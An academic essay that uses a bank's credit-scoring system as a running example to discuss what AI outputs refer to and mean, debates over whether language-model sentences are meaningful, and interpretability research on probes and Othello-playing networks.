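Most people would say that the printout is about the applicant, no matter whose payments are in the record, because the bank ran the program to decide on her application. If they are wrong, Lucie can complain only of a mix-up over names. Theirs is a good answer, but it depends on what the printout is for, not on where the information came from. Cappelen and Dever similarly hold that what an output is about depends on the interpreter's aims. The dominant source then matters less than Evans intended.

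### From a list to a claim

A spreadsheet might have "Lucie" in one cell and "high risk" at the top of a column. The name refers to Lucie and the heading to the property of being high risk, but the spreadsheet doesn't say that she is high risk until somebody ticks the box where they meet. Philosophers call applying a property to a thing predication. Cappelen and Dever follow Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, who hold that propositions represent things only because people apply properties to things, as someone does when she looks at a ball and judges it to be red.

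SmartCredit presumably doesn't judge anything. Cappelen and Dever propose that a mental act counts as predication because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. Something in a machine could have that function too. When SmartCredit matches Lucie's record with the output "high risk", it predicates high risk of her if the job of that step is to get the bank to treat her as a risky customer. Mścisławski calls this chapter a surprising twist because it treats the connections made earlier as far from sufficient. But he considers it a strong advantage that the proposal isn't tied to any particular kind of system. The step could take place in a neural network, a COMPAS-style formula or a clerk's head.

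The proposal needs a source for SmartCredit's function. A heart got its function from natural selection, but a machine's function would have to come from somewhere else, and there are three obvious candidates. Two of them are the designers, who meant the program to pick out bad borrowers, and the bank, which uses the output to accept or refuse applications, whatever the designers had in mind.

The remaining candidate is a history of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this idea to language models, proposing that the function of a set of weights depends on its part in reducing the error during training. The paper acknowledges that the comparison with evolution is imperfect, because mutations are random whereas training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the error. A bank that trained a dozen networks from random starting weights and kept the best would come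 a little closer to natural selection.

The candidates agree when everything goes well, but disagree over the assessor who marks down reliable tenants. A network that copies his prejudice has done what reduced its error in training, so on the selection view it has done its job, even though it hasn't done what the designers wanted. Whether it has failed the bank depends on how the bank uses the scores. They might still serve the purpose of a branch that used low scores to find customers for expensive insurance.

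Even a successful account of predication would not show that SmartCredit asserts anything. A loan officer who says "If Lucie is high risk, we'll ask for a guarantor" applies the property to her without committing himself to the claim that she is high risk. Likewise, the bank might run the program on Lucie's record just to test new software, and get the same printout. Cappelen and Dever treat commitment as a further question and sketch a programme for studying it, though Mścisławski notes that Cappelen is sceptical about the whole category of assertion.

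### A bank that changes its target

In their last chapter, Cappelen and Dever consider systems whose goals change. The bank in their example first trains its system to predict default. It then notices that some defaults cost it far more than others, and retrains the system to predict costly default. Later it retrains the system again for overall profit. Suppose that throughout these changes the program outputs "yes" or "no" for each mortgage application.

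At the start, "yes" seems to mean that the applicant is unlikely to default. How unlikely depends on what mistakes cost. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the standard formula. If *θ* is the probability above which a decision maker should act, then *θ*/(1 − *θ*) equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed event. Suppose the bank loses $1,000 by refusing a good customer and $9,000 by lending to one who defaults. The ratio is 1 to 9, so the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of defaulting is above 10%. Lucie's is 12%, and the program prints "no".

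Now the bank takes the cost of each default into account. Lucie's flat would sell for nearly as much as she owes, so her default would cost only $3,000. The ratio becomes 1 to 3, the threshold rises to 25%, and the program prints "yes". Her chance of defaulting is still 12%. If the bank has kept the old network and moved only the threshold, we can say that the number inside the program still means what it did and that only the meaning of "yes" has changed. If it has retrained the network on costly defaults, the program may no longer contain a number that stands for her chance of defaulting. The bank could also make the change less visibly, by altering the error score but not the labels. As *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) explains, every proper score weights the possible thresholds in some way, and the Brier score weights them equally. A bank that cares mostly about thresholds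 near 10% can pick a score that gives those thresholds the most weight.

If the target is overall profit, "yes" means something even further from what Lucie would take it to mean. A customer who is always a month late and pays a fee each time may earn the bank more than one who pays on time. "Yes" might now mean that lending to Lucie would increase the bank's profits, which could be true because she will struggle to pay on time. Or it might be an instruction to lend rather than a claim about her, in which case it could be good or bad advice but not true or false.

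The remedy gives no single answer. "Yes" is still about default if the designers' original purpose counts, but about profit if the latest round of training does. The loan officer, whom nobody has told about the retraining, uses it to reassure applicants that they can afford the loan. Anchoring by training doesn't settle the matter either, when each round starts from the weights that the last one left. The old default cases then lose influence as new cases accumulate, much as the villagers who remembered Turnip did, and the meaning needn't have changed on any particular day. The knowledge-maximizing rule also gives different answers for different people, because the bank's managers would learn most from a "yes" about profit and Lucie from one about whether she can pay.

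As Mścisławski says, the book leaves the reader with an outline. The outline is useful because it identifies the facts on which a score's meaning might depend, and the bank could look up most of them: the labels, the error score, where each entry in a record came from, and what the designers were asked to build. But it doesn't explain how to weigh these facts when they conflict, so two people could apply it carefully to the same printout and reach different conclusions about what the printout means. This matters little when the facts agree. A bank that had trained one network on one well-checked set of labels, and had only ever used it for one purpose, could give Lucie a fairly good account of what "high risk" meant. The bank that retrained twice could at least tell her the dates, and she might then discover that her neighbour's "yes" and her own "no" answered different questions.

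## Whether the sentences of language models mean anything

Suppose the bank replaces SmartCredit with a language model. A loan officer gives it Lucie's file, and it writes, "Lucie has missed three payments this year, so lending to her would be risky." SmartCredit's programmer chose the words "high risk", but nobody wrote this sentence for the model. The model learned to produce such sentences from an enormous amount of writing in which people used the same words with their ordinary meanings. The word "payments" already has a meaning, so the question now is whether it keeps that meaning when a model produces it.

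Philosophers who doubt that language models mean anything often compare them to a parrot, or to an ant that happens to trace words as it crawls across a beach. Putnam used a similar ant in 1981. If the ant traced "Lucie has missed three payments", anyone who knows English could read the words, but the ant would have told nobody anything about Lucie. Being able to read a language model's sentence may likewise not be enough to show that it means anything.

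Three things could be in dispute: whether a model's sentence means anything, whether the model means anything by it, and whether the model believes it. In people, one of these can be true without the others. A man who recites a Finnish sentence without knowing Finnish may mean nothing by it, even though the sentence has a meaning. A liar who says "I paid on time" means that she paid on time, but doesn't believe it. So a model's sentences may have meanings even if the model has no beliefs, and an argument that they do may not be evidence that it has any.

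### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known sceptical argument in 2020. They distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they defined as the relation between that form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. A model trained only on text receives the forms without the intentions, so they concluded that it cannot learn how the two are related.

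Bender and Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything the two people write about, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying itself. Its small talk is convincing. Then the person at the other end writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be no help, since it couldn't recognise a bear or a stick if it saw one.

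The octopus example has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour, because chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. If they can do so because they have read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had read only two people's messages, then the octopus's problem was having too little text rather than having only text.

The example could still show that the octopus means nothing by its messages, however useful they are, but it doesn't follow that the messages themselves are meaningless. If the octopus sends "There is a storm coming", the person on the island will understand the sentence, and may look up and find that it is false. Bender and Koller's definition makes the speaker's intention part of meaning, which excludes the possibility that a sentence has meaning without such an intention.

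A model trained on text may still learn something about meaning. Grindrod (2024) points out in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that statistical analysis often recovers things that nobody recorded in the data. Early language networks, for example, represented each word as a list of numbers, and researchers found that the numbers for "man" and "woman" differed in roughly the same way as those for "king" and "queen", though no one had labelled any of these words as masculine or feminine. But this concerns only how words relate to one another. Grindrod accepts that a network would do just as well at predicting text in an invented language whose words stood for nothing. To connect the word "queen" to any actual queen, we need to look outside the text.

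### Words with a history

Externalists reply to Bender and Koller that people can talk about things they know almost nothing about. In a case slightly adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, a student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. The proof was Kurt Gödel's, so her statement is false, but it is still about Peano because she got his name from people who use it to refer to him.

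Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models get their words in much the same way. Models learn from text in which people had already used the words for particular things, and this history settles what the words refer to. It also distinguishes a model from the ant. If English speakers had called the capital of France "Lutetia", a model trained on their writing would call it that too, but the ant would have crawled along the same path.

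Even if this argument shows that the model's words refer, the model might still mean nothing by them. Kripke's account, which inspired the argument, also requires speakers to intend to keep using a name for the same thing. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention would have to be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to belong to a community of speakers, since few people could report having it. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none that models can't.

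Grindrod tries to explain meaning without requiring the intention. Philosophers had mostly been applying theories of mental content to language models, for instance by asking whether a model's internal vectors could be about the world. He thinks theories of linguistic content suit the question better. Someone who uses a public language relies on connections to the world that other people have already made, so she has to meet weaker requirements than a creature whose thoughts must be about things without that help.

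One of the theories Grindrod adapts comes from Evans's later work. Evans held that a name belongs to a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers in the community can recognise the bearer and add to the information, while consumers only draw on it. Lucie's friends are producers for the name "Lucie", and a loan officer who has only read her file is a consumer. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can still refer to him. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of all the names they use. They have stored a lot of the information that goes with names, since they can give it in answer to questions and rephrase it on request.

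This is an attractive middle position. When a model writes "Aristotle", its sentence is about Aristotle, but the model depends on people to keep names attached to their bearers, as Bender and Koller might have insisted. Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because different people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that something else, such as how the conversation continues, could settle which of them an output is about. He admits that much remains to be done, especially for words like "that", whose reference often depends on a gesture or on something the speaker can see.

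The other theory is Millikan's. She holds that words survive because they are useful to speakers and hearers. People go on saying "It's raining" because hearers then expect rain, which is usually good for both parties. A particular use of the sentence has this function because of the history of earlier uses, whatever the speaker is thinking. In Grindrod's version, a use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why it was repeated. The function doesn't help to explain why the ant produced a word, but a language model produces "raining" partly because its training text contains many cases where people found the word useful for talking about rain.

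Grindrod thinks this excludes the bigram model, a much simpler program that chooses each word based only on the one before. He thinks its analysis of past usage is too shallow. But a bigram model also prints "raining" because people found the word useful, so it's hard to see why Millikan's theory would exclude it. It might be better to say that its words have meanings but its longer sentences are accidents, because the way it strings words together doesn't depend on what people use whole sentences for.

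### Libraries and new names

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked in 2024 whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. Bibliotechnism, their name for the library view, holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that their text has meaning only because people wrote the text they learned from. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful in this derivative way, although the photocopier has no intentions. Unlike a photocopier, models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence can still have derivative meaning, because the process that produces it is sensitive to whether readers of the language could understand it.

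They see a more serious problem in names that a model makes up. Suppose the bank's model reads thousands of files and writes in its report, "The Ashby group pays late every January." Nobody has used the name before. It seems to stand for eleven customers who all work for the same seasonal business. If so, the name refers to them, but its reference can't come from anything people wrote.

If the report had first defined "the Ashby group" as these eleven customers, a defender of the library view could say that the name got its meaning from the existing words in the definition. Without a definition, it looks as if the model itself gave the name its meaning, which a library could not do, though a librarian could. Lederman and Mahowald observe that this would not be mysterious if the model had intentions. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind, the model has intentions if attributing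 them to it explains its behaviour well.

One could instead say that the loan officers give the name its meaning when they work out which customers the report must be about and start using the name themselves. But if one of them takes the Ashby group to be the residents of Ashby Road, he seems to have misread the report, and he couldn't have misread it if the name meant nothing until he and his colleagues decided how to use it.

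### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than Bender and Koller and deny that even a model's most ordinary sentences mean anything. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have attitudes of the right kind.

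So whether the sentence means anything depends, in their view, on whether the model could mean anything by it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous words to support the claim about intentions. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though all the evidence available to her hearers suggested otherwise. Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman, which gives four readings.

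More generally, they argue that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's words to one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about a car if Sita is speaking British English and about footwear if she is speaking Canadian English. The intentions they have in mind needn't be conscious. Sita intends the animal if her concept of the animal explains her saying "bat".

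Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalist point that the student can refer to Peano while knowing nothing true about him. But they deny that deferring to other speakers can replace intention. A general intention to belong to the community of English speakers would not settle which kind of bat someone is talking about. Deferring also takes something more specific than learning a word from other people. If the student later gave the name to a pet, as in Kripke's aardvark case, she would need a new concept for the new use. They argue that models lack the concepts that deferring requires, and so cannot defer to anyone.

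They make a similar objection to Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has a single vector for the name. If most of the training text that contains the name is about the boxer Muhammad Ali, the proposal implies that the name refers to the boxer even when a model reports some other Muhammad's credit score.

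Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models seem meaningful because readers give them an "ersatz meaning", treating the text as if a competent speaker had produced it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model answers that a bat can, they will take "bat" to mean the animal, because the answer is then relevant and informative. This resembles Cappelen and Dever's knowledge-maximizing rule, but it is a way to choose the most useful pretence, not to work out what the output means. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a photocopy of *Silent Spring* keeps Carson's meaning because the machine preserves what she wrote, but a language model doesn't preserve any particular text. People can understand its output in line with the conventions of English, but this shows only that they can give it an ersatz meaning.

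### Where the argument is weakest

They argue that models lack intentions partly because the letters "b", "a", "t" get the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so nothing inside the model could favour one meaning. But the vector is the same only at the first step. As Grindrod explains, the networks behind current chatbots replace each word's initial vector with a new one that mixes in information from the surrounding words. In a toy version with two numbers per word, "bat" might start as (1, 1), "cave" as (4, 0) and "cricket" as (0, 4). If the network adds half of the neighbouring word's vector, "bat" becomes (3, 1) next to "cave" and (1, 3) next to "cricket". Real networks do this many times, with thousands of numbers per word.

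When a chatbot answers the question about flying mammals, the internal state that leads to the word "bat" can differ from the state that leads to it in an answer about cricket. This doesn't prove that the model has a concept of either kind of bat. But on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an intention depends on which internal representation explains the word, so they need to show that these states don't represent anything, and the claim about a single vector can't show that. That claim also doesn't settle the case of the boxer, because the model that reports a credit score receives the applicant's file as input.

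Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If speakers of English* wrote exactly the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model's outputs are not sensitive to meaning. But people who used "snow" to mean coal would not write "Snow is white" nearly as often. For the texts to stay the same, the new meanings would have to fit the world about as well as the old ones do, as when "water" means XYZ on Twin Earth. Externalists already expect the same internal state to go with different meanings in such cases, in people as well as in machines.

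The claim that meaning requires the producer's intention is open to a different objection. Sita's case suggests that a speaker's intention can override the context when the two conflict, but the context may still help settle the meaning when there is no intention. A computer at a railway station might assemble the announcement "The train to Oslo will depart from platform four" from recorded words, even though nobody has ever said or intended that sentence. The announcement surely means that the train will depart from platform four, and passengers who miss the train because it left from platform six can complain that the announcement was false.

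Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the railway company intended the system to make announcements in Norwegian or English, and recorded the words for that purpose. But a company that runs a chatbot also intends people to read its output as English. Grindrod, following the philosopher Emma Borg, suggests that speakers' intentions may have been needed to set up a language's conventions, but not each time something follows them. If that is right, the people who made the language and those who run the chatbot supply all the intentions its sentences need. Some of its sentences may still be indeterminate because two readings fit both the words and the context, as with Maya's glasses. "Lucie has missed three payments" is not indeterminate in this way, at least when the model has just received her file.

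The argument from intentions is more persuasive as an argument about whether the model means anything by its sentences. A speaker presumably needs intentions to mean something, and a railway computer has none.

### From answers to beliefs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models say nothing meaningful because they have no intentions. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reason in the opposite direction, from the claim that ChatGPT answers our questions to the conclusion that it has intentions.

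"Going Whole Hog", by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, argues that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. The paper starts from what it calls an observation, that when someone asks ChatGPT what the capital of France is, ChatGPT understands the question and tells her that it is Paris. It then adds assumptions that we rely on when we deal with people. On these assumptions, anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about the topic and believes what it knows. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. The paper declines to discuss whether ChatGPT is conscious.

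They claim only that answering questions is strong evidence of having a mind, not that it is what having a mind consists in, so thought experiments like the octopus don't worry them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, he may be innocent, but that mere possibility is no reason to doubt his guilt. A sceptic has to identify something that minds need and show that ChatGPT lacks it.

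However, "ChatGPT told me that Paris is the capital of France" could mean just that ChatGPT produced a sentence with that meaning, which is easy to accept. To conclude that ChatGPT has intentions and beliefs, Cappelen and Dever need it to mean that ChatGPT told the user this in the way a person would. Borg, whom they quote, holds that the outputs of language models are meaningful but are not assertions, because models aim at plausibility rather than truth. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also say many false and irrational things, yet still aim at the truth.

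They defend the observation by arguing that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them. They would put our accuracy at well over 99%, since hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour lacks one. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly. But this estimate comes from a narrow range of cases, as if a stop-sign detector had been tested only on photographs from a single collection. Until recently, only people could hold a long conversation, so fluent conversation was an excellent sign of a mind. We can't infer from those cases how reliable the sign is for machines trained to continue human writing.

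Cappelen and Dever concede in a footnote that if we recognise minds only by recognising people, we shouldn't expect to be reliable about minds in anything else. They answer that we readily attribute thoughts to strange-looking creatures in fiction. But the author of a story has already decided that the creatures in it have minds, so readers can hardly be wrong to attribute thoughts to them.

The evidence is also weaker if a system without beliefs would behave in much the same way. Suppose a model that believed Paris was the capital of France would give the right answer 99% of the time, and one that believed nothing but had learned from the same text would give it 95% of the time. If we start by thinking the two equally likely, a right answer should raise our confidence that the model has the belief from 50% to only about 51%. Cappelen and Dever say that a long run of correct answers would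 look like an unexplained fluke if the model had no knowledge, but training on mostly true text could explain it. But the 95% figure is invented, and it would have to be much lower for problems whose answers appear nowhere in the training text.

### Whether the 2021 demand still stands

In 2021 Cappelen and Dever wanted a metasemantic argument before taking even a printed English sentence at face value. In 2025 they reject the idea that we should first find a theory of reference and then check whether ChatGPT satisfies it: "We no longer think that's the way to approach these issues." They point out that we find out whether someone speaks Mandarin by getting Mandarin speakers to talk to them, not by consulting a theory of what Mandarin is. They are also far more confident that ChatGPT can talk about Paris than they are in any theory of how words refer.

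Cappelen and Dever thus largely concede the objection that interpretation, such as Ventris's, can succeed without a theory of meaning. They still want philosophers to work out the right version of externalism, but now to explain how ChatGPT can talk about Paris rather than to justify saying that it does. They even count ChatGPT's abilities as further evidence for externalism.

Cappelen and Dever's withdrawal of the demand for a prior theory doesn't obviously extend to SmartCredit, because their argument depends on conversation and a credit-scoring system can't hold one. They also still make a similar demand about what goes on inside a network. If researchers find that one part of it responds most strongly to images that look like a dog's snout, Cappelen and Dever ask what makes this a representation of snouts and not just a response to certain pixels.

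Talking to a model is good evidence of what its sentences mean, because we can ask it to rephrase them and check whether its answers are consistent. It is weaker evidence of what the model believes, since a model trained on the writing of people with beliefs will sound like them whether or not it has beliefs itself.

### Attempts to explain the appearance away

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, assess the two most common arguments that language models only seem to have minds. One argument cites the models' failures. A student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised answers without understanding arithmetic. Language models likewise sometimes solve a problem and then fail a slightly altered version. For example, when a riddle whose answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother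 was changed to say that the mother was dead, some models still gave that answer.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may fail at a task for reasons other than lacking the relevant ability. Models had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. This is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, and nobody concludes that they can't think. These examples weaken the inference from a single failure, but Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a broad pattern of failures would still count against attributing an ability.

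Another approach is to explain a language model's behaviour by its causes. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain what it does. She thinks there is a simpler explanation for what language models do. Where people place words in texts correlates closely with what the words mean, so a system that tracks only placement will produce text that makes it seem to track meaning.

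Grzankowski and colleagues answer arguments of this kind by questioning whether the two explanations compete. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing her nerve cells, and it may still be true that she reached for it because she was thirsty. Similarly, predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may just be solving a small problem in logic. A model trained to predict text may have learned to reason in order to do it. Explaining a model's behavior by what it knows also often helps us predict what it will do next, whereas explaining it by arithmetic on vectors helps little.

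They grant that the strategy works better against some claims than others. If a model writes that it is in pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text may completely explain why it does. They therefore defend only the modest position that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute states such as knowledge, belief and desire to language models, provided we understand these states in an undemanding way. Further evidence could defeat that reason. They advise much more caution about consciousness.

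Much depends on what "undemanding" means. If a belief is any state that is useful to attribute to a system when predicting its behaviour, some models very probably have beliefs, but a chess program might too. Titus sets a stricter condition, that meanings inside the system help explain its behaviour, and behaviour alone is unlikely to show whether they do.

The difference can matter to the loan officer. If Lucie's file records only two missed payments, the model's sentence is false, and Lucie can have it corrected without anyone settling what the model believes. But the officer also wants to know how far the error has spread. If the model lists three dates when he asks for them and uses three payments in its later calculations, it makes sense to say that it believes there were three, and he should expect the same mistake wherever the number matters. If it lists two dates and then writes "three"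 again in its summary, he can't predict what it will write next by attributing either belief to it.

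## What experiments on internal states show

When a model lists two missed payments and then writes "three", the bank's engineers can record every activation, the numbers the network computes to produce a word, and look for a pattern that varies with the number of missed payments. If they found a state that stood for three payments and led the model to write "three", they would have what Titus asks for, a meaning inside the system that helps to explain its behaviour.

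Researchers usually begin such a search by training a small model, called a probe, to read a chosen property off the activations, or by using a program called a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into simpler features, which they then label. Afterwards they may change the activations to see whether the network behaves as they would expect from the label.

These methods support different claims, and papers often fail to distinguish them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods used to support them, and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the methods had shown. On their account, a successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, and a successful intervention shows that changing the activations changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. The claim that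 the network represents the property goes further than either result.

### What a probe can find

Suppose engineers know which of 10,000 customers missed a payment. They run each customer's file through a network and record 512 activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total is positive for customers who missed a payment and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new files, the activations carry information about missed payments.

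Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers inserted into a network's layers. They add that finding information in a layer doesn't show whether or how the network uses it. The information may just have been present in the input.

The probe may also have computed the property itself instead of finding it in the network. If the activations preserve everything in the file, a powerful enough probe could learn to detect whether the number of letters in a customer's name is prime. Its success would not show that the network represented that property.

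Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language network, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe that did well on them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

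| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes label parts of speech almost equally well, but the large non-linear one learns nonsense labels nearly as well, so we can learn little about ELMo from its success. The check also changed a comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have looked better only because probes can identify individual words more easily from it.

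Other researchers doubted that random labels were a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its random label never varies, so the control task rewards pure memorising in a way that real language doesn't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels and about 94% on real ones. These scores made it look unselective, although it had looked like the most selective of all in the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. They probably can, since a state that identifies the word "cat" makes it easier to learn any label assigned to that word.

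Selectivity is therefore a rough guide to how much the probe contributes. Researchers still use it, and have adapted the controls to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat their controls.

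*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is reasonable if encoding means carrying information. But a probe that finds nouns also finds words that can follow "the" or "a" and name something, and comparing it with a probe trained on random labels doesn't help decide between these descriptions.

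### A network that learned Othello

The best-studied example is a network trained on Othello, a board game in which two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs of their colour on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares in the order they were played, with no description of the board, the colours of the discs or how discs are trapped. The model learned to continue a list with a legal move, and its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It did not do this by memorising the games. When Li and colleagues left out every game that began with a particular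 one of the four possible opening moves, a model trained on the rest still made only 0.02% illegal moves.

They then trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes did poorly, with errors on at least 20.4% of squares, while non-linear probes got this down to 1.7% in the best layer. On an untrained copy of the network, the error rate of non-linear probes never fell below 25.4%, so the probes alone could not account for the result, and training had made the position much easier to read.

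Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by editing it. In a position with a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer, because those layers partly restored the original board. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If the altered board had nine legal moves, they took the network's nine top choices and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

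They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors was only 0.06. The network's choices therefore fitted boards that no list of legal moves leads to. This counts against the view that the activations are about the list of moves and that the board exists only in the researchers' description, a view one could otherwise defend because the list determines the board. A critic could still say that the network has a separate state for each square, that each of these states is about the list, and that the edit combined states that never occur together. That reading also fits the results, but it is hard to state without mentioning the board.

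The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and could match the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy, even without labelled examples.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Because their linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network and changed only the labels. They labelled discs "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. (The network produces moves for both sides, so it has no discs of its own.) Linear probes got at most 75% of squares right with the old labels and 99.6% with the new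 ones.

Some simple algebra explains why. Let *t* be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A disc is "mine" when *c* and *t* have the same sign, so the number

*m* = *c* × *t*

is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the network stores *m* and *t*, then a probe can recover the colour only by multiplying them, and a linear probe can only add. The best it can do is find the empty squares and guess the colour of every disc. That would make it right about 53% + 47%/2, or 76% of the time, which is close to what the linear probes achieved.

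Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by adding a single list of numbers to the activations, which pushed a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". This was simpler than the older method, which adjusted the activations step by step. When they changed a disc's owner, the new method averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as the older one. When they removed a disc, it averaged 0.02, compared with 0.11.

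Probe accuracy can't settle whether the state is about black discs or about the current player's discs. Non-linear probes decode the colours almost perfectly, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other. Li and colleagues' edits don't settle it either, because when Black is to move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning "yours" into "mine".

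If a disc stays black for ten turns, a state that meant "black" should stay the same, while a state that meant "mine" should switch every turn. The simple code that Nanda and colleagues found does switch. They could also add the same numbers for "mine" whichever player was to move, whereas numbers for "black" would have to change sign every turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which had the same result with linear probes, points out that these labels suit the rules, because a player needs to know only which discs are her own and which are her opponent's to tell whether a move is legal.

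This is good evidence for "mine", but it relies on a preference for simple codes. One argument for the preference is that each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can use linearly stored information directly, whereas a non-linear probe may perform a step that the network never does. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless warn against "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of distance squared.

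"Mine" also has competing descriptions. On a given turn, the discs that belong to the player to move are exactly the discs that can serve as one end of a trap. The two descriptions pick out the same discs in every Othello position, so no experiment on Othello positions will distinguish them.

The board doesn't explain everything the network does, either. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, averaging 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them, so the network was still using the board, perhaps along with something else.

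### Looking for truth

Other researchers have looked for a state that means something like "this is true". A reliable probe for truth could show that a model was lying, or that it represented Lucie as having missed two payments while writing that she had missed three.

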